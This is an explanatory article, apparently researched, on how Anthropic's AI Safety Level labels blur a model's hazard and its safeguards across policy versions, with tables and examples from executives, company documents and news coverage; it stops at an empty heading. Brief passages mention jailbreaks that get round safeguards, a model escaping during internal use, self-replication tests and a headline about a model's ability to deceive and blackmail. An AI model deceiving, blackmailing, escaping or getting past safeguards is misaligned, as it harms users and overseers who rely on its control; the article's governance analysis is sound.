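# Ambiguity in AI safety levels that name both a model's hazard and its safeguards

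## What AI safety levels are and how one name came to mean two things

AI safety levels (ASLs) are numbered tiers that the AI company Anthropic introduced in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its own models. Higher numbers indicate more dangerous models and stronger protections around them. Anthropic originally used the same label for a model's level of danger and its level of protection.

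A model's danger depends on what it can do, for instance whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its protection is a separate matter of which safeguards the developer has built and switched on. A company can heavily guard a fairly harmless model or release a dangerous one with too few safeguards. A reader who sees "an ASL-3 model" therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether it describes the model's abilities, the company's safeguards or both. Anthropic kept the term but rewrote its definition in 2024 and again in 2026, so the meaning of an ASL claim depends partly on which version of the policy was in effect when someone made it.

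### Models, weights, thresholds and safeguards

Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer produces one by training, a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Ordinary customers use the model without access to the weights, by sending requests through an app or a programming interface (an API) to computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Anyone who obtains the weights and has enough hardware can run the model privately and retrain it however they like.

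Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) divided the dangers this way. Deployment risks arise from active use of a model by customers or the company's own staff. Containment risks arise from merely possessing a model. For example, a thief might steal a model that can help produce weapons of mass destruction, or the model might escape on its own during internal use. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that was directly caused by a model and could not have happened without it.

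Safeguards are the protections against these risks, and they divide in much the same way. On the deployment side, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller AI models that screen inputs and outputs) and enforce rules on what customers may do. On the security side, they restrict and monitor access to the weights. A developer needs both, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and train the refusals away.

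A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. For example, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The threshold concerns the model's underlying ability. A classifier that blocks every question about pathogens makes the product safer but doesn't change that ability, so a good safeguard is not evidence that a model is below a threshold.

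### The biosafety levels behind the name

Anthropic modeled the ASLs "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels (BSLs), the standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. American biosafety practice has two scales, each running from 1 to 4. Risk groups rank the organism. A microbe in Risk Group 1 does not cause disease in healthy adults, while one in Risk Group 4 causes serious or lethal disease for which doctors usually have no treatment or vaccine. BSLs specify the laboratory's precautions. At BSL-1, staff work at an open bench and wash their hands. At BSL-4, they wear air-supplied suits or handle organisms inside sealed cabinets, in an isolated part of the building.

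The two numbers often match, but they don't have to. A laboratory chooses its biosafety level after assessing the work itself, including how much of the organism is present and whether the procedure throws droplets into the air. HIV belongs to Risk Group 3, yet laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at BSL-2 and move to BSL-3 when they grow the virus in concentrated form. Because the scales have separate names, a virologist can state both the virus's risk group and the laboratory's biosafety level without confusion.

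Anthropic adopted the biosafety scale for precautions but created no counterpart to the risk group, so one label had to name both the hazard and the safeguards. Anthropic blurred the two in its own account of the analogy, writing that the highest BSLs "include specific dangerous pathogens that exist today". Strictly, a biosafety level consists of practices, equipment and building features, and the pathogens belong to the risk groups. Anthropic was making a different and reasonable point, that nobody had yet built the models the upper ASLs would cover, so the company would have to write many of the rules as it went along.

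### Version 1.0: capabilities and measures in one row

Anthropic's 2023 policy centers on a table with one row per level. Each row lists the level's name, the dangerous capabilities, the containment measures for storing the weights, and the deployment measures. ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess, and it requires no measures. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of danger. Such a model might provide information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. ASL-3 covers models that show low-level autonomous capabilities or to which access would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The same row requires security that makes theft of the weights unlikely by attackers without state backing and expensive even for states. It also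 requires experts to test every form in which the company offers the model.

In this layout, "ASL-3" names the whole row. The prose around the table uses the names less consistently. In the list of initial commitments, Anthropic describes ASL-2 as "the security and safety measures" it will take with current models. In the next item, it describes ASL-3 as "a set of dangerous capabilities", along with the measures to adopt before training or deploying a model that has them. The notes in the table's margin differ too, with "our current safety level" beside ASL-2 and a note beside ASL-3 that the company is preparing "these measures".

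The policy defines an ASL-3 model entirely by its abilities. A model qualifies if it can do at least one of two things, either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of the original training. The first is to substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. The second is to show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, which the policy defines as a 50% overall success rate on a listed set of tasks. A model that met either condition would be ASL-3 even if Anthropic had none of the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

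Anthropic defines ASL-2 in the main text as a class of "models", but explains in a footnote to that sentence that it intends "ASL-N" primarily to mean a specific set of safety measures, as BSL-N does. It treats calling a model ASL-N as an informal usage that is "colloquially useful" when the model has capabilities meriting those measures.

The footnote connects the two senses by defining an ASL-3 model as one with capabilities *requiring* ASL-3 measures and none that merit ASL-4 measures. "Requiring" refers to the safeguards the model should have, whether or not it has them. The policy's main promise depends on this distinction. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to comply with the procedures for the corresponding level. If an ASL-3 model had ASL-3 protections by definition, there would never be a reason to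 pause.

Even as a name for the hazard, a model's level could change under version 1.0 without anyone altering the model's weights or safeguards. Anthropic explained in another footnote that it measures risk against a baseline of the harm people could do without the model. A model that first merits ASL-3 measures could later drop to ASL-2 if biological or cyber defenses improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available by other means. Anthropic excluded rival language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom in which each developer points to the others.

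The double meaning caused little trouble in September 2023. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2, and it had already promised many of the ASL-2 measures elsewhere. As long as a developer's safeguards keep up with its models' capabilities, both meanings give the same number, so nobody needs to distinguish them. The numbers differ when the safeguards fall behind, which is also when an outsider has most reason to ask about the level.

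### Version 2.0: the term narrows to safeguards

Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite dealt with the problem directly by defining "ASL Standards" as sets of technical and operational measures for safely training and deploying frontier models. Each consists of a Deployment Standard, which covers safe use by customers and employees, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the weights and other unauthorized access. The 2023 text classifies Claude 2 as ASL-2, whereas the 2024 text describes all current models as meeting the ASL-2 Standards.

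Anthropic gave the hazard its own term, the Capability Threshold. It defined this as a level of ability, specified in advance, at which keeping a model under its existing safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk and the safeguards need to be upgraded to a higher standard. The Required Safeguards specify which standard then applies. This is close to the arrangement in biosafety, with the threshold corresponding to the risk group.

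With separate terms, the policy could treat different hazards differently. A model that crosses the CBRN threshold needs both parts of ASL-3, deployment and security. The 2024 policy had a second threshold, for models that can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. For these models, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard and expected that they would need a higher one, but it did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The policy therefore allowed a model that crossed only the second threshold to run under ASL-3 security and ASL-2 deployment safeguards, a combination that no single number describes. Cyberattacks had no threshold. Anthropic listed them as a capability to keep assessing, so a model could become more dangerous in that respect without any level changing automatically.

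Anthropic states in the changelog entry for version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, reprinted in version 3.0 (2026), that "ASL" now refers to groups of safeguards and that "it previously also referred to models". The company says it made the change to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of to broad categories of model.

The separation was not quite complete, because a safeguard standard still has to be measured against a hazard. In its report on putting the ASL-3 Standard into practice, Anthropic quotes the deployment requirement, which is to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". That capability was CBRN weapons, and the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. A claim that a model meets the ASL-3 Deployment Standard therefore needs to name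 the capability, since meeting the standard for CBRN weapons does not show that the model resists helping with, say, fraud.

Anthropic published two revisions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1 in March and version 2.2 in May, and both open with the same definition of ASL Standards as measures. The March revision added a CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programs and split the research threshold in two. It also dropped the commitment to define the next level in advance. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is also a reason not to sort hazards into numbered tiers. Yet the same entry describes the old commitment as covering "ASL-N models", a usage the company had retired five months before the March revision.

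The May entry in the changelog introduces another source of confusion. By then the thresholds had their own numbers, such as CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 (research and development), and Anthropic discusses both as capabilities that correspond to the ASL-3 Security Standard. The numbers match for CBRN but not for AI research, so a reader who saw that a model had reached "level 4" on research would have been wrong to infer ASL-4 protection.

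Version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to withstand. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, arguing that the dangers at this level come mostly from many people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. Even if this argument is right, the same term, "ASL-3 security", covered fewer kinds of attackers in late May 2025 than in April.

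### Version 3: levels for the present only

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy from scratch. Version 3.0 contains a table of capability thresholds, with the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic asks the industry for strong arguments that the risk is contained, rather than a numbered list of controls. A short appendix, "Notes on ASLs", explains what happened to the old levels. The company still uses them to distinguish the protections it maintains for existing models. For future capability levels, it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should address.

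ASL-2 and ASL-3 refer to working sets of protections, but the current policy has no list of controls under the name ASL-4. The industry column mentions "RAND SL4" as a rough guide for security against well-resourced attackers. That level belongs to a separate scale that the research organization RAND drew up for protecting model weights, and its resemblance to "ASL-4" is coincidental.

ASL-3 now covers more than one hazard. The first row of the table concerns non-novel chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. The second row concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For these, Anthropic plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to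 a wider range of uses. Under version 3.0, a model described as having ASL-3 protections may have crossed one of these thresholds, both or neither, since a company may always protect more than it must. Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold does not use the levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic commits instead to pursuing the relevant goals in a separate public roadmap, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

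Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026, and none dropped the term. Version 3.4, the latest, keeps the appendix, and its main table still includes the phrase "our ASL-3 protections." Anthropic's roadmap includes the same phrase in an example of how the policy pushed many departments to work together.

Anthropic has meanwhile adopted separate labels for the hazard. The table describes the first threshold only as "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", but the documents that accompany new models shorten this to CB-1 and use CB-2 for novel weapons. Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models of 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, though this is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced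 attackers. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Both passages describe only what the models can do, and their safeguards are described elsewhere.

CB-1 thus replaces "ASL-3" as the name for the hazard, while "ASL-3 protections" still names the safeguards. Anthropic's most recent models show why one number is no longer enough for both. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The two products can therefore be described together when the subject is the underlying model's capabilities, but not when it is their safeguards.

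The newer labels need a version number too. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3, of May 2026, a model meets it if it can substitute for scarce human experts, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one of the periodic assessments that version 3.0 introduced, devotes a section to this change. Two CB-2 judgments made a few months apart may therefore use different criteria.

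The dates below are those on which each edition took effect.

| RSP version | In effect from | What "ASL" names |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Both a class of models, defined by capability, and the safety measures such models require; a footnote makes the measures primary |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Safeguards only, as a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Safeguards only |
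| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Safeguards only, with more kinds of insider outside the scope of ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 24, 2026 (3.0) to July 8, 2026 (3.4) | The protections Anthropic maintains for existing models; no levels for future capabilities |

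## Working out what an "ASL-3 model" is being said to be

Anyone checking the statement "Claude Opus 4 is an ASL-3 model" first has to work out what it means. The policy version in force at the time is a starting point, but the words around the label are usually a better guide, because people at Anthropic kept using the older sense of the term after the company retired it.

### Four claims behind one label

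The strongest claim is that the model crossed the capability threshold, meaning the developer has established that it has the dangerous ability. For ASL-3, that ability has mostly concerned CBRN weapons.

A speaker may instead mean that the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, so its policy requires ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement about Claude Opus 4, explains this rule. The company must adopt the higher standard when a model reaches a threshold, and also when it has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. A model can therefore need ASL-3 safeguards under the policy and later turn out to have been fairly harmless.

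The speaker may instead be describing the model's protections, meaning that it runs behind ASL-3 classifiers and that the developer stores its weights under ASL-3 security, which implies nothing about the model's abilities.

The remaining possibility is that the model triggered a warning-sign test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that the company needs an early warning system with enough buffer that it is unlikely to miss the danger. Because developers design such tests to go off early, a model can trigger one without crossing the threshold.

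Anthropic also attaches the label to individual test scores. Its February 2026 Risk Report gives an "ASL-3 threshold" of 0.8 for two virology tasks and 2.8 for a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. The trial's measure is the ratio of people's scores with the model's help to their scores without it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above the threshold on one of the virology tasks, at 0.912. Claude Opus 4 fell below the threshold in the trial, at 2.53, and Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. Someone who infers a model's level from a test score could therefore reach different conclusions from different tests. Since version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic has relied on an overall case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious.

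### Six situations the label might describe

The three claims that aren't about test results depend on what the developer knows about the model's abilities and which protections are in force. The developer may have ruled out that the model crosses the capability threshold, failed to rule it out, or established that it does. The protections may be ASL-2 or ASL-3. The table shows which claims are true in each of the six combinations.

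| What the developer knows | ASL-2 protections in force | ASL-3 protections in force |
|---|---|---|
| It has ruled out a crossing | None | Protected to ASL-3 |
| It has not ruled out a crossing | ASL-3 required | ASL-3 required; protected to ASL-3 |
| It has established a crossing | Crossed; ASL-3 required | Crossed; ASL-3 required; protected to ASL-3 |

Weaker models normally fall in the top left cell. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched alongside Opus 4, is an example. Anthropic was comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and kept the model under ASL-2, so it is not an ASL-3 model in any of these three senses.

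In the top right cell, the developer has shown that the model is well below the threshold but applies the stronger protections anyway. Opus 4 would have ended up here if later tests had cleared it and Anthropic had kept its safeguards in place. Anthropic said at launch that it might remove or adjust them if the model was cleared. A reader who takes "ASL-3" as a warning about such a model is mistaken, but the mistake probably does little harm.

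Opus 4 started out in the middle right cell. Anthropic had turned on the ASL-3 protections and could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold. In the bottom right cell, the developer knows the model has the dangerous ability and runs it with the matching safeguards. All three claims are true there, so it matters least which one the speaker meant.

The middle and bottom cells on the left are the dangerous ones. In the middle cell, a model that might be able to help someone make a weapon has only baseline protections. This could happen if a developer released a model before its safeguards were ready, or found new evidence about a model already on sale. The bottom cell is worse because the developer knows about the ability and the safeguards still fall short. In both cases, a speaker can truthfully say "ASL-3 model", meaning the hazard or the protections the model ought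 to have. A listener who thinks the term describes protections in force will be wrongly reassured.

The bare label therefore fits five of the six cells, all but the top left. Finding out which claim the speaker intends narrows the options, but never to a single cell. "It crossed the threshold" leaves two cells, "it is protected to ASL-3" leaves three, and "it requires ASL-3" leaves four. Someone who has learned about only the model's ability or only its safeguards still has to ask about the other.

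If triggering a warning-sign test is also enough to earn the label, the label rules out none of the cells. A model could trigger a test, pass a closer examination and stay under ASL-2 protections, which would put it in the top left cell.

Denials are just as ambiguous. "This is not an ASL-3 model" might mean that the developer has not established a crossing, that the policy does not require ASL-3 safeguards, or that the model doesn't have them. At least one of these is true in every cell of the table except the bottom right, so this reassuring denial can be true even of the worst case, a model with a known dangerous ability and only ASL-2 protections.

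The rows also describe the developer's evidence, which may be wrong. If the developer tested a model badly, the model could be in the top row even though it has crossed the threshold.

### Verbs, nouns and dates

The verb attached to the label is the quickest clue to its meaning.

| Wording | What it most naturally claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "reached" or "crossed" ASL-3 | The model has the dangerous ability | Whether the safeguards are on; whether the speaker only means a test score |
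| "classified as" ASL-3 | Someone assigned the model to a tier | Whether the tier describes ability or safeguards |
| "requires" ASL-3 | The policy demands the standard | Whether the developer has established a crossing; whether the safeguards are on |
| "released under" ASL-3 | The safeguards were in force at launch | What the model can do; whether the safeguards are still in force |
| "treated as" ASL-3 | The developer acted as if the model belonged in the tier | What it had actually found out about the model |

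"Classified as" is the least useful of these, since both hazards and safeguards can be classified. "Requires" has two meanings, and Anthropic used both in its announcement about Opus 4. It wrote that its policy obliges it to upgrade safeguards when it cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold. It also wrote that it had not yet determined whether the capabilities of Opus 4 "actually require" ASL-3 protections. These statements are compatible, because the policy can require a safeguard when a model's abilities are in doubt, even though a perfect measurement might show that the safeguard isn't needed. A reader who sees "requires ASL-3" has to work out which meaning the writer intends.

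The noun after the label often shows more clearly than the verb whether a hazard or a safeguard is meant. "ASL-3 Standard", "ASL-3 protections" and "ASL-3 measures" refer to safeguards, while "ASL-3 capabilities" and "ASL-3 risks" refer to hazards. "ASL-3 model" could refer to either. Writers do switch between the two meanings within a few lines. A passage of Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4, quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, contains both "ASL-3 measures" and "ASL-3 risks", and the nouns make both phrases easy to understand.

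The date of a sentence can rule out some readings. The official meaning narrowed to safeguards on October 15, 2024. Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and had deployed all its earlier models under ASL-2. If a sentence written before that announcement calls one of its released models "ASL-3", it can't be a correct report of the safeguards.

The relevant policy version can be later than the one in force when the model came out. Opus 4 launched under version 2.2 (2025), but Anthropic states in the February 2026 Risk Report that version 3 (2026) governs every model the report covers, whatever its launch date. Readers should therefore interpret the launch announcement under version 2.2 and the report under version 3.

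### How Anthropic's leaders used the term after October 2024

Amodei recorded the podcast interview a few weeks after the company redefined ASLs as safeguards. He told the host, Lex Fridman, that "today's models are what's called ASL-2" and that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would be ASL-1. He described ASL-3 as the point at which models become helpful enough to increase what non-state actors can do, and said the company will take special security precautions when it gets there. In this account, as in the 2023 policy, the level describes the model and the safeguards are the response to it.

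Amodei also used the newer sense. Asked about timing, he said that Anthropic was preparing "ASL-3 security measures" and that he would not be surprised to "hit ASL-3 next year". The first phrase is about safeguards and the second about capabilities. He spoke of hitting ASL-3 as something that would happen to the company and said it was very hard to predict, whereas the date for finishing the safeguards would have depended mainly on Anthropic's own engineers. Fridman had asked when "several of the triggers are fired", which is closest to the warning-sign reading, and neither man distinguished between the three senses.

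By March 2025 Amodei was explicitly defining the term by capability. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described "an ASL-3 model" as one that could let an unskilled person do things that today take something like a PhD in virology. He said the company's latest model "isn't ASL-3 yet but it's getting there". A model can approach ASL-3 in this way, without anyone working on the safeguards, only if the label refers to capability. He also described biosafety levels as a measure of how dangerous pathogens are, but that is what risk groups measure.

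His denial was true on every reading, because the model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had determined did not require ASL-3 protections and had deployed under ASL-2. But a listener could not have known this from the sentence alone.

Michael Froman, the council's president, asked Amodei whether a company that reaches level three can go backwards. Amodei explained the levels but didn't answer that part. The answer depends on what "level three" means. If it refers to safeguards, a developer can lower them whenever it chooses. If it refers to doubt about whether a model has reached the threshold, better tests can resolve that doubt by showing that the model was below it all along. If it refers to the model's ability, the model keeps that ability unless someone changes the model, although under the 2023 policy its level could also fall if the outside world became better defended.

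Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was more careful when Perrigo interviewed him about Opus 4 for the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that when the company is unsure whether it can rule out the risk, it prefers to "work under the ASL-3 standard", and that it was not claiming to know the model was risky. His wording places Opus 4 in the middle right cell and would be a good template for other speakers.

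Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and was posting in a personal capacity, returned to the capability sense when he wrote that the company had tested Opus 4 and found that it "was not ASL-4". He listed the "ASL-4 thresholds" as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. But under the policy then in force, the AI R&D-4 threshold corresponded to the ASL-3 Security Standard. The matching numbers appear to have misled an expert inside the company, which is stronger evidence of a problem than a similar mistake by an outsider would be.

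### The label in Anthropic's documents

Company documents also mix the senses, usually with enough context to recover the meaning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, the launch post for a smaller model in late 2025, says the company released the model "under" the ASL-2 standard, then refers in the next sentence to the model's "ASL-2 classification". The standard is a set of safeguards, but the classification could be a judgment about the model. The slip is harmless here because the same paragraph reports that testing found only limited CBRN risks. The reader therefore learns both the hazard and the protections, and Haiku 4.5 belongs in the top left cell.

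A phrase in Anthropic's published summary of Claude Sonnet 4 could cause more confusion. The company wrote that it released the model under the ASL-2 Standard, "the same safety level" as Sonnet 3.7. In ordinary English, this means the two models are equally safe. Anthropic meant that both had the same tier of protections, which they could have even if one were considerably more capable than the other.

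The February 2026 Risk Report is harder to interpret because Anthropic uses both forms throughout. It has a heading for the safeguards on "ASL-3 models" and, a few pages later, one for the risks from "models under ASL-3 protections". A table of models helps because its column is titled "Deployment safeguards classification", so "classification" can only refer to protections. The table lists Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as ASL-3 and Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 as ASL-2. Anthropic also gives any derivative of a model, such as a fine-tuned version, the same designation as the original.

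Above that table, Anthropic defines models with ASL-3 protections by their safeguards, but defines models with ASL-2 protections by their lower capabilities, which it gives as the reason for protecting them less. A reader can therefore draw a stronger inference about a model's capabilities from "ASL-2" in this report than from "ASL-3".

Anthropic writes that its models under ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and that it is highly uncertain about this. Since the launch of Opus 4, it has required ASL-3 safeguards for any model with similar or greater general capabilities. An "ASL-3 model" in this report is therefore a model that Anthropic protects to ASL-3 because it is roughly as capable as Opus 4 or more so. Anthropic has not established that such a model crossed the threshold, so the report's use of "ASL-3 models" is not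 proof that any did. All such models belong in the middle right cell.

Anthropic argues in an appendix that the tiers are "descriptively useful" because it deploys and protects ASL-2 and ASL-3 models in concretely different ways. That is a fair defense of the label as a name for safeguards, but a weaker reason to keep the phrase "ASL-3 models" when "models under ASL-3 protections" is only two words longer.

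### What journalists and other readers made of it

Several news stories covered this decision when Opus 4 launched, and Axios misread it most clearly in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*. Axios reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it was classifying it as Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'", and had added safety measures as a result. This treats the level as a finding about the model, but Anthropic had said it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections. Axios's description fits the bottom right cell, while Opus 4 belonged in the middle right one. The article overstated what Anthropic knew about the hazard but correctly reported stronger safeguards.

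Crouse (2025), in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, came much closer. She reported that Anthropic could not rule out the higher risk and had applied the stronger tier proactively. But she also wrote that the model "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, which is slightly too reassuring. That claim is easy to confuse with the correct one, that the model had not been shown to pass the threshold. Anthropic had left open whether it did.

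Fortune's article uses ASL-3 in both senses, and so implies something false. It states that Anthropic was categorizing Opus 4 under ASL-3, which is true if the category refers to safeguards. It later states that models in this category meet more dangerous capability thresholds, which is true only if the category refers to abilities. Together, these statements imply that Opus 4 had met such a threshold. Between the two statements, the article correctly reports that Anthropic was launching the model under the stricter standard proactively, but says that the company hadn't ruled out the model meeting "the ASL-2 threshold", when the open question was about ASL-3.

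Other outlets used the label mainly as a name for safeguards. Perrigo called the measures themselves "ASL-3" and explained separately that Anthropic was not certain about the risk. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025) described a "safety protocol" that Anthropic had activated. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) combined both senses in one sentence, calling ASL-3 a "classification" that "introduces stringent safeguards". It also reported that Anthropic could not clearly rule out the danger.

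Specialists, too, can leave out one of the term's two meanings. GovAI wrote that the first version of the policy used "AI Safety Levels" as the name for the required mitigations. This agrees with the footnote in that policy but leaves out that Anthropic also called models ASL-2 and ASL-3 at the time.

The journalist Garrison Lovely encountered the ambiguity when he asked Anthropic about its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025), a spokesperson replied that the levels now map to increasingly strict safety measures. After publication, the company added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The first reply was about safeguards and the second was about hazards, so the question "has Anthropic defined ASL-4?" had no single answer. One reader of the article on the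 EA Forum, a discussion site, wrote that they were "slightly confused" about how a model reaching ASL-3 differs from Anthropic treating it as if it had. This is the difference between the bottom row of the table and the middle one.

These examples show that people misread the label, including some who are paid to follow the subject, but not how often. Most come from coverage of a single launch, several of the articles correct the error a paragraph later, and none of the sources measures how readers understand the label. All of the examples also concern a model that had its ASL-3 protections at launch, so the errors were about the hazard. No one made the more serious mistake of hearing "ASL-3" and assuming safeguards that weren't there. Researchers could measure readers' understanding directly, and fairly easily, by showing people the bare sentence "this is an ASL-3 model" and asking which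 of the six cells it allows.

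## Checking whether the model crossed the capability threshold

The hazard part of an ASL-3 claim concerns only what the model can do. To check it, a reader needs the exact threshold, the tests the developer ran and the conclusion the developer drew from them.

For Claude Opus 4, the threshold was CBRN-3, which Anthropic defined as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In the system card for the Claude 4 models, the technical report published at their launch, Anthropic added that it measures this help against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. The fixed baseline matters because each new model might look harmless if it were compared only with the last one.

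The definition leaves a lot to judgment because the policy has no figure for how much help is "significant" and Anthropic's wording varies. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), the full report behind the Opus 4 announcement, describes the threshold as helping people with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" these weapons. Help with a single step might be enough under that wording, whereas replacing "or" with "and" would require the help to extend to using the weapon.

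The threshold also covers more than the public evidence does, so an outsider who checks a "CBRN" finding is mostly checking a finding about biology. Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and it does not publish the results.

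### Testing the ability without the safeguards

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 should describe a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not its safety features stop it from cooperating. This was because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its refusals by fine-tuning, a small amount of further training. A model also counted as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of its training, including before anyone had trained it to refuse.

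Version 2.2 keeps this approach. It requires testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft are possible, and to work with models that lack the safety mechanisms. Anthropic therefore runs many of its tests on "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse. If testers used the ordinary product, a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

Refusal rates are not evidence of whether a model crossed the capability threshold. Without the ASL-3 safeguards, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of a large set of plainly harmful requests, and its predecessor Sonnet 3.7 to 98.96%. These rates are nearly identical, yet Anthropic found Opus 4 substantially more capable in the areas that matter for CBRN weapons.

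### Early triggers in version 1.0

Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute and promised to test again after every fourfold increase.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100. A model that just misses triggering them at 99 units is tested again by 396, well short of 600. Anthropic also tested every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run. The buffer is large enough only if the tests trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level, and nobody had a precise way to confirm that.

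A triggered test was a reason to investigate. If the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause and find out whether the test had been too cautious. A false alarm led to new tests. If the model was close to the next level, the pause would last until Anthropic had defined that level and built its security measures. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. A reader who learns only that a model "triggered an ASL-3 evaluation" doesn't know which of these happened.

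### Showing that a model is far enough below the threshold

Under the later rule, Anthropic must show that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold before keeping it under ASL-2, even if there is no sign that the model has crossed the threshold.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first does a quick check of whether the model is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. A model counts as notably more capable if its effective compute has increased fourfold or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have accumulated. If neither applies, the model normally needs no further testing, so the finding for an older model can carry over to a newer one.

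In a full assessment, Anthropic must identify the most likely and serious ways someone could misuse the model and provide strong test evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It must also show that people with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get sufficiently useful results, and informally forecast how scores might change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. If it isn't, Anthropic acts "as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this could continue for a substantial period with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

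The choice of tests also affects what a developer can find. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, in which a poor score shows that a model lacks an ability, from rule-in tests, which can establish that it has one. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and usually involve trials with people. Anthropic prioritized rule-out tests for the Claude 4 models, so the fact that it didn't find Opus 4 had crossed the threshold is weak evidence that the model hadn't.

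### Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4

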